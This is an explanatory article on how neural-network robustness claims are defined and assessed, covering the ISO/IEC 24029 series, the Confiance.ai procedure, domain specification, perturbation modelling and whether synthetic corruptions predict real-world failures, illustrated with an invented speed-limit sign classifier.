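# Robustness Assessment Models for Neural Networks

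## What does it mean to claim that a neural network is robust?

A robustness assessment model is a documented scheme for deciding whether a neural network still works well enough in a particular use when its inputs differ from normal ones. Engineers need such schemes because a network can do very well in tests and then fail in service. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) collect several cases in *Beyond generalization*, including a network that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays but owed its good test results partly to details unrelated to the disease, such as hooks at the edges of the images.

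A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple processing units joined by links, each with an adjustable number called a weight. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a non-linear function (such as a threshold) to the sum, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples with known answers. An image classifier is a function *f* that takes *n* pixel intensities and returns *m* probabilities, one for each class on a fixed list, such as car or airplane. It labels an image *x* with the most probable class, argmax *f*(*x*). Such a classifier gives every image a label from its list, even a photograph of something that is not on it.

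A perturbation is a change to an input, or to the conditions behind it, that the network should withstand. Some perturbations come from the sensor or the surroundings, such as camera noise, rain, fog or bad light. Freiesleben and Grote cite a field study in Thailand of a network that had matched certified eye doctors at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy. It could not grade many of the clinics' retinal photographs because the lighting there was poor. Other perturbations are deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, describes a well-known case in which a small sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier label it a speed-limit sign. The data can also shift, so that the mix of inputs changes even if no single input looks odd. A network that learned in 2020 to recognise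 COVID-19 from symptoms would have relied on dry cough and loss of smell, but by the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and both were less common among patients.

These kinds overlap (Freiesleben and Grote classify the Thai clinics as data shift). The distinction between deliberate attacks and the other kinds matters most in practice, because an attacker searches for the most damaging input, while fog occurs in easy and hard images alike. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 accordingly treats attacks as a security issue and natural corruption as a safety issue.

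### "Under any circumstances"

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of documents on neural network robustness, numbered 24029. The first, an overview titled *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". A note to the definition says that it covers hardware failure as well as unusual data.

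No useful classifier meets this definition if it is read literally. Suppose a classifier reads speed-limit signs for a car, and mud covers the camera lens. The camera now produces the same black image whether the sign ahead shows 50 or 80. The network computes one label for each input, so however well it is trained, it gives both signs the same label and must be wrong about at least one of them.

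Testing whether a network is robust requires a list of the circumstances the claim covers. A million photographs taken in rain, fog and low sun would be good evidence about those conditions, but not about a cracked lens or a sign half under snow. Without the list, nobody can work out what share of the circumstances the photographs cover. A mathematical proof about "every input" must also start from a definition of the set of inputs. Even with such a set, testers cannot simply try everything, because there are 256 to the power 3,072, or about 10 to the power 7,398, possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels for each of the three colours.

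ISO/IEC do not really ask anyone to test the literal definition. The workflow in the 2021 overview begins with a statement of robustness goals. The draft of the series' third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025), repeats "under any circumstances" but then requires the organisation to document the intended domain and the atypical circumstances it is considering, and to set a threshold in advance. The definition therefore works as the name of a quality but not as a claim about a product. By June 2026 ISO/IEC had registered the final draft of the third part for formal approval.

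Freiesleben and Grote arrive at the same repair from philosophy. On their account robustness always relates two things: a target that should stay stable, such as accuracy, and a modifier that changes, such as the weather. It also has a domain, meaning the range of changes under consideration, and a tolerance. The target *T* is robust to the modifier *M* if

*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in the domain,

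where "do(*M* = *m*)" means setting the modifier to the value *m*, *d* measures how far the target moves, and α is the tolerance. Suppose a classifier is right 98% of the time in clear air and 95% of the time in the thickest fog under consideration, which is also where it does worst. With a tolerance of five percentage points it is robust to fog, and with a tolerance of two it is not. The network is the same in both cases. (Freiesleben and Grote's "domain" is a range of changes. In the ISO/IEC series, and from here on, the domain is the set of inputs that the network should handle, described by bounded attributes such as lighting or object size.)

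### Stable, accurate, reliable

A classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable, because no noise, fog or attacker can change its answer. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of a function that always returns 1, which it counts as robust in the strong sense but useless, since it has no predictive power. Measuring the loss of performance instead of the stability of the answer does not reveal this problem either. On an equal mix of ten animals, the "dog" classifier is right 10% of the time in both clear air and fog, so its performance does not drop.

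It helps to keep three numbers apart, as *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) does: accuracy on clean inputs (*A*), the share of predictions that survive the perturbation unchanged (*A*\*), and accuracy on the perturbed inputs (*Ã*). A user mostly cares about *Ã*, and *Ã* depends on both of the others. For a poor classifier, with *A* below one half, more stability even makes things worse. Take two classes, and assume that the perturbation flips right and wrong answers equally often. Then

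*Ã* = *A* × *A*\* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *A*\*).

With *A* = 0.4, raising *A*\* from 0.6 to 1 lowers *Ã* from 0.48 to 0.40, because the perturbation had been correcting some of the mistakes.

Reliability is harder to separate from robustness, and the standards are inconsistent about how the two relate. Wang and colleagues found that ISO/IEC's quality model for AI systems lists robustness as a component of reliability, whereas in two other ISO/IEC documents robustness includes reliability. One workable distinction is that reliability depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a sign classifier misreads 1% of signs in clear air and 10% in fog. At a site where fog affects 2% of readings, it misreads about 1.2% of signs overall. At a site where fog affects 30%, it misreads 3.7%. The classifier is equally robust to fog at both sites, but it is less reliable at the second, where its overall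 error rate is about three times as high.

### One image or every image

The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), deals with mathematical proof and distinguishes local from global robustness. In its example of local robustness, the network correctly labels a photograph as a car, and the property to check is that it gives the same label to every image made by rotating that photograph by up to 5 degrees. A tester who tries each whole degree in both directions checks 11 angles, including the original, but still can't be certain about 3.7 degrees, whereas a proof would cover all the angles in between.

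Research papers more often describe the neighbourhood by pixel values than by angles. In the form that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses, a network is locally robust at an image *x* if, for all images *x*₀,

‖*x*₀ − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies argmax *f*(*x*₀) = argmax *f*(*x*).

With the usual choice of distance, this means that no change of up to ε in each pixel alters the label. The formula does not test whether the original label is correct, so a network can satisfy it on an image of a truck that it consistently labels "car". ISO/IEC's example avoids this by starting from an input that the network labels correctly.

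A local result applies to only one photograph. Global robustness would cover all possible inputs, and the obvious way to define it is to require the formula above to hold at every *x*. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, show that if the inputs are real numbers, no classifier that gives more than one answer can meet this requirement, however small ε is. Some inputs always lie right next to the boundary where the answer changes. In one of their examples, a classifier with a single input is trained on five points, labelled 0 at 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4, and labelled 1 at 0.7 and 1.0. It classifies all five correctly, and its answer switches at about 0.6946. With ε = 0.2, four of the five points are locally robust, and the point at 0.7 is not. But the inputs 0.694 and 0.695 get different labels and are only 0.001 apart, and closer pairs exist for any smaller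 ε.

Hornischer proves that restricting global robustness to realistic inputs is not enough by itself to allow a network to give different images different labels. Suppose any realistic image can be continuously changed into any other, passing only through realistic images. Then any realistic image can be reached from any other in steps smaller than ε. Global robustness requires the label to stay the same at every step, so a globally robust network must give every realistic image the same label.

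The assumption about continuous change can fail if the domain is well chosen. Photographs of a 50 sign and an 80 sign blend into each other through ever thicker fog, until both are plain grey. A limit on fog density removes that route, and a minimum sign size removes the similar route through ever smaller signs, but badly worn digits may well leave another one open. Researchers have also weakened the robustness requirement. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal by Leino and co-authors that lets the classifier refuse to answer near a boundary, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) requires robustness only at inputs where the network's confidence is high enough. The computation needed for proof remains a problem. According to the same paper, tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier tools for this confidence-based version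 handled tens at most.

A robustness claim about the sign classifier should therefore concern how often the network fails across a stated domain. A result about one photograph is too narrow, and a guarantee for every conceivable image is unachievable.

### The parts of a testable claim

A testable claim has eight parts: the network version, the intended use, the domain, the perturbations, the expected behaviour, the measure, the threshold and the confidence. Such a claim about the invented sign classifier could read as follows.

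> Version 1.0 of the classifier, as installed on the car's computer, reads speed-limit signs from the front camera so that the car can display the current limit to the driver. It returns the correct limit in daylight for signs at least 32 pixels wide in the image, even when the sign is rotated by up to 10 degrees in either direction, there is fog up to density D, or both. For an image drawn from a stated distribution of such scenes, the probability that it fails to do so is at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

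D stands for a density that the developer would have to give in a physical unit, such as visibility in metres. The 1 in 1,000 and the 95% are placeholders, and a real developer would have to justify both.

The claim needs to state the version so that readers know which network the evidence is about. Developers often train the same design several times from different random starting points (seeds), and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that provable robustness varies extremely between the resulting networks. Naming the weights may not be enough. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, whose parameters are exact real numbers, from the deployed one, which a computer runs in rounded arithmetic. A proof about the first need not hold for the second, so the claim includes the words "as installed on the car's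 computer".

How much failure is acceptable depends on the network's intended use. A wrong number on a car's display is a minor problem because an attentive driver can ignore it, but the same error in a system that sets the car's speed could cause a crash. If a robustness claim doesn't state the intended use, evidence that was good enough for the display may be taken as sufficient for the speed controller.

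If a robustness claim leaves out the domain, disputes about it are impossible to settle. Suppose a tester shows the classifier a sign eight pixels wide and it fails. The developer can answer that such signs never counted, and neither of them is wrong. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" and gives the example of a face detector whose domain includes only faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels. Stating the limits protects the developer and warns the buyer. A misreading at night would not refute the claim above, because the claim does not cover night-time conditions.

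A robustness claim should name the perturbations it covers. Otherwise, a buyer may assume that a classifier tested only on rotated signs is also robust to fog or stickers. The claim should also name any combinations it covers, since a classifier can pass tests on rotation and on fog and still fail on a rotated sign in fog. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft requires tests of meaningful combinations for that reason.

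If a robustness claim doesn't state the expected behaviour, a speed-limit sign classifier that always answers "50" can pass as robust. Specifying that the classifier "returns the correct limit" rules this out and makes clear that the output should change when the sign does, which requiring only stability would not.

The choice of measure can make a network look more robust. For the earlier classifier, with 98% accuracy in clear air and 95% in fog, a vendor could advertise 95% accuracy in fog or a loss of only three percentage points, while a critic could point out that errors rose from 2% to 5%, two and a half times as many. All three descriptions are correct, so if a claim does not name its measure, the writer can pick the most convenient one afterwards.

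Similarly, a developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results can always choose one that the network meets, so ISO/IEC's draft requires it to be set "ahead of the assessment".

Finally, the confidence describes how well a finite number of tests supports the threshold. Suppose the classifier labels 100 independently drawn test images without a mistake. At 95% confidence, this result rules out only failure rates above roughly 3%, thirty times the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, because a classifier that fails on 2.9% of images would still label all 100 correctly about once in 19 attempts.

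## What steps does a formal robustness assessment follow?

In a formal robustness assessment, assessors follow a written procedure to find out whether a network meets a testable claim. ISO/IEC's 2021 overview describes a typical procedure with six steps: state the robustness goals, plan the testing, conduct it, analyse the outcome, interpret the results, and decide whether the network has met the objective. Assessors can use mathematical proof, which engineers call formal verification, but an assessment can be formal without it.

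### From the goals to the decision

The assessors first identify what they will test and choose the metrics. They then set decision criteria, which the relevant stakeholders can approve. For a hypothetical sign classifier, the target is the correct reading of rotated and fogged signs, the metric is the share of images it misreads, and the criterion is that this share is at most 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

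Planning produces a testing protocol, the only document that ISO/IEC name in the workflow. It sets out the rationale, objectives and design of the tests, how the testers will run and monitor them, what records they will keep and how they plan to analyse the results. For more detail, ISO/IEC refer to the definition of a clinical investigation plan in a standard for trials of medical devices. The parallel is a good one because medical researchers write down their planned analysis in advance so that they can't choose a favourable one after seeing the data, and robustness testers face the same temptation.

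The protocol for the sign classifier would have to fix the number of test images and the number of failures allowed. If the testers plan to use 5,000 independently drawn images, they can allow only one failure. A classifier with a true failure rate slightly above 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 4% of the time, which is within the 5% risk allowed at 95% confidence. If they allowed two failures, it would pass about 12% of the time.

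The protocol also contains the requirements for the test data, including the ranges of values and the edge cases. ISO/IEC warn that the scale and diversity of the data can affect robustness, as can the choice between real and synthetic examples. They do not cover methods of obtaining data in detail, so much is left to the assessor. For example, a foggy image can be a photograph taken in real fog or a clear photograph with grey added by a program, and a classifier may classify one correctly but not the other.

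ISO/IEC sort the methods into three groups. Statistical methods compute reproducible measures on specified datasets. Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a domain. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, and their results include subjective assessments, so another team may not be able to reproduce them. The test on 5,000 images is statistical, whereas an engineer who drives the car for a month and notes suspicious readings uses an empirical method. ISO/IEC expect assessors to combine methods.

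The testers then carry out the protocol, on the road, in simulation or both, and analyse the outcomes with the metrics from the goals step. ISO/IEC treat interpretation as a separate step, which matters if, for example, the sign classifier fails on 4 of the 5,000 images. The measured failure rate of 0.8 in 1,000 is below the threshold, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1.8 in 1,000, so the result does not support the claim. An engineer who looks at the four images might also notice that they all show a tilted 80 sign in thick fog. The classifier therefore fails the assessment, although the test has not shown that its true failure rate is above the threshold.

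ISO/IEC does not name a separate document for the steps after planning, so the protocol must specify which records the testers keep. A later reviewer would want at least the individual test outcomes, the exact network version, the calculations, and the decision with its reasons. The reviewer could not find a pattern in the failures from the overall failure rate alone.

### Going back after a failure

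When the network misses the objective, the assessors analyse the process and return to whichever earlier step needs correcting. ISO/IEC's examples are adding goals, changing or adding metrics, considering other aspects to measure, and planning the tests again. All of these change the assessment rather than the network. Sometimes that is the right response, for instance if some of the fog images were mislabelled. But a team under pressure to release could use the same loop to adjust the metric until the network passes, and the workflow description has no rule against this.

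Repeating a test until the classifier passes makes the test easier to pass, even if its rules don't change. Suppose testers assess the earlier classifier, which fails on slightly more than 1 image in 1,000, and draw 5,000 fresh images after every failed round. The classifier has about a 19% chance of passing within five rounds, compared with 4% in a single round. Testers should therefore report every round with their decision, including the failed ones.

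A retrained network is a new version, so the earlier results do not automatically apply to it. If the developer trained it on the images it failed on, the testers also need new images. The ISO/IEC draft of the third part of the series advises taking care to keep test sets "semantically" independent of the training data, as far as is practical. Two frames of the same sign from the same drive are different files, but they are so similar that one is a poor test of a network trained on the other.

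Retraining may not solve the problem. ISO/IEC note in the overview that the known defences against adversarial examples are only partly effective. They suggest that the system can instead signal a problem whenever it meets a kind of input that testing has shown to be troublesome. For example, the car could blank its speed-limit display in thick fog. The assessors would then also have to test how reliably the car detects thick fog, and the draft third part explicitly allows for assessments of this kind.

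### How the ISO/IEC series divides the work

The 2021 overview is a technical report. It gives background on the methods and does not impose requirements on anyone.

The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), guides assessors in choosing and applying formal methods. An attempt at proof can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. If the result is inconclusive, the assessors have not met their objective, even though they have found no fault, and the sensible response is usually to return to planning and choose another method. ISO/IEC (2023) groups the properties to be proved into four types: stability (the output stays the same), sensitivity (the output changes only within limits), relevance (the output depends on acceptable features of the input) and reachability (whether a system the network controls can reach certain states).

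The third part covers statistical methods and has taken longer. The British Standards Institution issued the ISO/IEC draft on 2 February 2026, and ISO/IEC closed the consultation on 28 April. A draft needs the approval of at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and the final draft then needs a confirmation vote under the same rule. ISO/IEC had registered the final draft by June, but ISO (2026) did not list it among the final drafts that went to a vote in July, so the vote had either begun before July or not begun by August. The publicly available text is still the earlier draft, dated 8 December 2025, which carries a warning that it may change.

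In that draft, ISO/IEC describe the two kinds of method as complementary. Formal methods can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under locally varying conditions, while statistical methods can explore those conditions more widely. Before attempting a proof, the assessors must specify in detail how the network should respond to a perturbation. For some statistical tests they can leave this implicit in the data, because the label "80" on a foggy photograph already gives the expected answer. None of the three parts is devoted to empirical methods, although the overview has a chapter on them that covers field trials.

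The series also has to fit with ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model that lists robustness as a component of reliability. Performance in the 24029 series is called "functional correctness" in that model. A company using both would report the sign classifier's accuracy in clear air under functional correctness and its loss of accuracy in fog under reliability.

### The Confiance.ai process

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, has developed a more specific procedure. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe the version that perturbs a set of test data. They say it measures "empirical robustness", although ISO/IEC's classification would count most such tests as statistical, because another team could reproduce them on the same data. A companion process uses formal verification, which Awadid and Robert consider infeasible for some types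 of model.

Before starting, the engineer needs a requirement that specifies the maximum tolerable deviation in the network's behaviour at a certain intensity of perturbation. If *P*(*s*) is the network's performance at intensity *s*, and *r* is the intensity in the requirement, the network must satisfy

*P*(0) − *P*(*r*) ≤ δ,

where δ is the maximum tolerable deviation. This compares the network only with its own normal behaviour, so a separate requirement has to cover its accuracy.

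The engineer first gathers the inputs to the test, including the task, the type of data and the type of perturbation, and then selects a tool from the programme's own set. One of these tools, AIMOS, simulates faults with physical causes, such as motion blur from a vibrating camera or missing lines from a failing sensor. The tool perturbs the test data and measures the network's performance, and the engineer compares the result with performance on the original data. What happens next depends on the size of the deviation:

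- If it is no greater than δ, the engineer reports that the network meets the requirement at the initial intensity.
- If it is slightly greater than δ, the engineer can lower the intensity until the deviation is within the tolerance.
- If it is much greater than δ, the engineer stops and reports the result, since Awadid and Robert do not consider it worthwhile to continue.

They give no figure for "slightly", so the engineer has to decide whether a given failure is a near miss.

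Lowering the intensity needs care because it weakens the requirement. Suppose the invented sign classifier reads 98.0% of signs correctly in clear air, and the requirement allows a drop of at most two percentage points at fog density D. The engineer measures 95.5% at D, 95.8% at 0.9 D and 96.1% at 0.8 D, which are drops of 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9 points. The search ends at 0.8 D, where the classifier passes, but the classifier still fails the original requirement at D.

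If the network passes only at a lower intensity than the initial one, the engineer must report how far the intensity had to be lowered. Awadid and Robert explain what to report after a pass at the initial intensity, but not after a pass at a lower one. Reporting only that the network "passed" would be close to meaningless, because the search is bound to succeed eventually. At zero intensity the perturbed images are identical to the originals, so the deviation is zero and every network passes.

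The pass at 0.8 D may also be partly due to luck. On a test set of 1,000 images, a drop of 1.9 points means 19 more misread signs than in clear air, and two more would have meant a fail. Since the engineer kept testing until one result passed, it would be worth confirming that result on new images.

A pass at 0.8 D also doesn't establish that the classifier copes with all thinner fog. Performance usually improves as a perturbation gets weaker, but not necessarily at every step. Awadid and Robert offer an alternative, which is to keep measuring until the intensity is close to zero, whatever the threshold. The engineer then has a curve of performance against fog density and can see whether it dips anywhere. This takes more computing time, but it seems the better default because a reader with a different tolerance can use the same curve.

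In the ISO/IEC workflow, lowering the intensity means going back and changing the goal. If stakeholders approved the original goal, the new one should also go to them for approval. Fog of density D will still occur on the road, so someone has to decide what the car does when the fog is thicker than 0.8 D.

There is little public evidence on how well the process works. Awadid and Robert say that Confiance.ai evaluated it on industrial cases, including weld inspection and demand forecasting, but the detailed results are confidential. They call the evaluation highly valuable because feedback from industry led to improvements in AIMOS. This suggests that engineers can use the process, but outsiders can't judge from it whether the process catches failures that a simpler test would miss. The programme places evaluation of the trained model before its implementation in software. For the sign classifier,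 whose claim concerns the network "as installed on the car's computer", the engineer would have to repeat at least some of the tests after installation.

### Organising by life cycle or by type of analysis

In the draft third part, ISO/IEC organise the assessment around the system's life cycle, from inception to retirement. The six steps are spread over several of its stages. The organisation documents its robustness objectives and metrics at inception, describes its data during design and development, and measures the network against the thresholds during verification and validation. If it splits the domain into regions for this measurement, it must justify the split, since a convenient choice of regions could skew the result. ISO/IEC also recommend checking whether a change of arithmetic or software during deployment has affected robustness, which would fill the gap that the Confiance.ai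 process leaves after installation.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft specification 42119-3, is organised by type of analysis instead: formal methods, simulation and evaluation (which includes statistical analysis and benchmarking). It covers whole AI systems, so an assessment of the sign reader would include the camera and display as well as the network. ISO/IEC do not prescribe a single approach for all systems, but they note that formal methods can help from early on, whereas simulation requires a prototype. The committee took the draft back after a first vote in 2025, and ISO listed a second vote due to end on 24 September 2026.

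The two ISO/IEC projects use the word "testing" differently. In the 2021 overview, a mathematical proof is one way of conducting a test, while in draft 42119-3, formal methods complement testing but are not part of it. A contract that requires a supplier to "test" a network for robustness should therefore specify whether a proof counts as a test.

DIN SPEC 92001-2 treats attacks and natural corruption as separate causes of robustness failures. This split could suit a company with separate security and safety teams, but someone would still have to combine their findings into one decision.

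These schemes differ in how much detailed guidance they give the assessor, but none sets a threshold for a particular product or specifies which perturbations matter for it.

| Scheme | What it fixes | What it leaves to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1, overview (2021) | The order of the six steps; a testing protocol before the tests; a return to an earlier step after a failure | The goals, metrics, methods and data; any limit on repeated rounds |
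| ISO/IEC 24029-2, formal methods (2023) | Four kinds of property, each with a criterion; a detailed expected response before any proof | The domain and the response to require |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, statistical methods (draft) | Duties at each stage of the life cycle; a threshold before the assessment; a documented justification of the data | The value of the threshold; which combinations of perturbations are meaningful; how often to reassess |
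| Confiance.ai process (Awadid and Robert) | The form of the requirement; a comparison with normal behaviour; three courses of action after the result | The intensity and the tolerance; what counts as "slightly" over; the wording after a pass at lower intensity |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3, verification and validation analysis (draft) | Three types of analysis, applicable to whole systems throughout their life | Which analyses to use and how to combine them with testing |

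## How are the intended use and its perturbations specified?

Under any scheme, assessors must specify for themselves which inputs the network should handle and which changes it should withstand. ISO/IEC (2023) describes the inputs, called the domain, by their attributes. An attribute is any property that people or instruments can distinguish, such as the length of a sentence or the size of an object in an image. The robustness specification should set bounds on each attribute.

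In their face detector example, a face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels and usually be more than 70% visible. The detector works best when the camera is level with the face, and performance degrades when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. A face 45 pixels square, three-quarters visible and seen from 10 degrees above is inside the domain, and a face 38 pixels square is outside it. A face seen from 35 degrees above is harder to classify, because the example specifies where performance starts to fall but not where the domain ends. To make the claim testable, a developer should turn such descriptions into hard limits or set a separate, lower threshold for the steeper angles.

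Engineers of automated vehicles use a related concept, the operational design domain. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes it as the conditions, such as environment, geography and time of day, under which the system should function. These limits apply to the whole vehicle, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that they do not always match limits on the data. Suppose the maker of the car with the invented sign classifier promises to read signs up to 30 metres away. At that distance, its camera shows a sign 32 pixels wide, so the car's limit matches the network's. If the maker switches to a cheaper camera with half as many pixels across the same view, a sign at 30 metres is only 16 pixels wide, which is outside the network's limit though still within the car's.

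The same paper points out that developers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the task completely. Nobody can list all the pixel patterns that show an 80 sign. A domain specification only has to limit attributes such as size and lighting, but it can easily leave one out. If it doesn't mention ivy, a sign 40 pixels wide in good daylight is inside the domain even when ivy covers half the number.

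### Inside and outside the domain

In the draft third part of the series, ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish two kinds of robustness, with the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions within the intended domain, such as distant voices in the background, a poor microphone or rare words borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs that typically occur outside that domain, such as Austrian German. The developer can test the recogniser on Austrian speakers without committing to support them, and the results show users what to expect if they use it for Austrian German.

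Inputs can also count as out-of-domain when only their mix has changed. In another of the draft's examples, the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in use 80% of the speakers are male. If the recogniser got 4% of men's words wrong and 8% of women's, its error rate would be 6% on the intended mix and 4.8% on the actual one. With 80% women it would be 7.2%. (The operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs in use, describes this mix.)

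The intended domain can differ from the training data. A developer may intend a classifier to handle fog but train it only on clear photographs. Training data can also include perturbations outside the intended domain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that today's huge web training sets already contain blurred and heavily compressed images. A modern network's good score on an older blur test may therefore show only that it has seen blur before.

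Moving the boundary of the domain changes the claim, even if the network stays the same. Suppose the sign classifier's true failure rate is 0.8 in 1,000 for signs at least 32 pixels wide, and 12 in 1,000 for signs between 24 and 31 pixels. With the limit at 32 pixels, the classifier meets the threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the developer lowers the limit to 24 pixels and a fifth of the images in the wider domain show the smaller signs, the failure rate becomes about 3 in 1,000 and the claim is false. A developer can also make a false claim true by raising the limit until the difficult signs are outside the domain. That is legitimate if the buyer knows about the change and the car handles small signs sensibly, such as by waiting until they are closer.

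### Finding the perturbations

Engineers can arrive at a list of perturbations by two routes, and ISO/IEC's draft uses both. On the top-down route, they divide the intended domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions, and keep dividing until they reach something measurable. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a format for driving domains that begins with scenery, environment and dynamic objects. For the sign classifier, "environment" would lead to weather, then to fog, and finally to visibility in metres. Engineers can also work backwards from an accident. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses fault trees for an automated parking system. These start with a hazardous event and trace the events that could contribute to it, which identifies the attributes that matter for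 safety.

The top-down route can be used before there is anything to test, and ISO/IEC recommend it for the inception stage, but it can miss perturbations that nobody anticipates. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign reader that detected a brake light as a sign in heavy rain because water droplets on the lens reflected the light. The detector gave the detection 83% confidence, although the classifier behind it labelled the object "unknown". An engineer could have listed rain, wet lenses and other vehicles without foreseeing this error.

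The bottom-up route starts from such failures and groups them into new kinds of perturbation. Field data can also correct a top-down guess about which conditions are hard. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a system with a camera and a laser scanner missed 0.72% of signs in fog and 0.52% in clear weather, but only 0.27% in heavy snow. The lower rate in snow may be due to drivers going more slowly, which gives the system more frames of each sign, rather than to the snow itself. The paper offers a similar explanation for its results in towns.

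The bottom-up route's main weakness is that it can only find conditions that have already occurred and been noticed. If a condition occurs in one image in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that 5,000 independent images will include no example of it. A domain boundary that engineers draw around recorded data has the same weakness, because data from one mild winter would leave out a harsh one. In ISO/IEC's draft, the organisation therefore starts top-down and adjusts the list during development, and any newly identified risk needs its own threshold.

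### From fog to formula

Each entry on the list then has to become a set of images. The simplest such set is the neighbourhood from the definition of local robustness, which mathematicians call a norm ball. Each pixel can change independently by up to ε, so the ball includes patterns that no weather would produce. A parameterised transformation gives a much narrower set. For rotation, it contains only the images *g*(*x*, θ), where *g* turns the image by an angle θ between −10 and 10 degrees. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe uniform haze in a similar way:

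*x*′ᵢ = (1 − ε) *x*ᵢ + ε*C*,

where *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ are the values of pixel *i* before and after the change, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), *C* is the colour of the haze, and ε now stands for its density. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of colour.

A norm ball is a poor substitute for this formula. For example, a 50 sign might have dark digits at 0.1 on a light background at 0.9, in haze of colour 0.9. At density 0.5, the digits rise to 0.5 and the background stays at 0.9, so a person can still read the number. But a norm ball wide enough to include this change of 0.4 in the digits also contains a blank grey image, where the digits rise to 0.5 and the background falls to 0.5. The same grey image lies in the ball around the 80 sign, so no classifier can be correct on every image in both balls.

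Researchers therefore use much smaller balls, which exclude any visible haze. But a network's tolerance of tiny pixel changes doesn't reliably indicate its tolerance of haze. Paterson and colleagues trained classifiers on seven German speed limits and calculated how much of each change caused two small ones to make a mistake. On one image, the first network failed at a pixel change of 0.002 and the second at 0.006, but the first withstood haze up to a density of 0.62 and the second only up to 0.53. On another image, both failed at a pixel change of 0.002, but the first withstood twice as much haze as the second. These are selected results from 30 images, so they show that the two kinds of tolerance can differ but not how often they do.

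*Occluded nuScenes* (2025) simulates dirt on the lens by blending the image with a picture of the obstruction, weighted by opacity. A thick speck of mud changes the pixels behind it almost completely and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas haze changes nearly all of the image.

Many tests use graded corruptions instead, where a program adds blur, noise or snow at a numbered level of severity. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows that "severity 3" can mean very different amounts of distortion for different corruptions, even within one benchmark. Two software packages offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but their levels don't match. Becker and colleagues also note that a network may cope with this artificial blur and still fail on blur from a moving camera. They recommend measuring how much each level changes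 the image. For a claim about a product, physical units are even more useful. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for robots that navigate by camera, sets its four levels of rain at 3, 10, 50 and 200 millimetres per hour, which a buyer can compare with a weather record.

### Does synthetic weather predict real failures?

The most direct recent evidence comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, a study of networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. They tested many such networks on photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, all at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average synthetic score correlated with the real one at 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. But the results for particular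 conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall correlation does not show that a claim about one product can be tested without photographs of such conditions, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from it that researchers need not take them. Synthetic fog accounted for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog (the squared correlation), and synthetic frost was a better predictor. This suggests that the overall correlation partly reflects some networks being better at everything. The study also used a single severity level, and *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of networks can change between levels.

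A more basic problem is that a correlation compares networks with one another, whereas a robustness claim concerns the failure rate of a single network. If every network failed exactly twice as often in real fog as in synthetic fog, the correlation would be 1. But a sign classifier that failed on 0.8 in 1,000 synthetic images would then fail on 1.6 in 1,000 real ones and violate its robustness claim.

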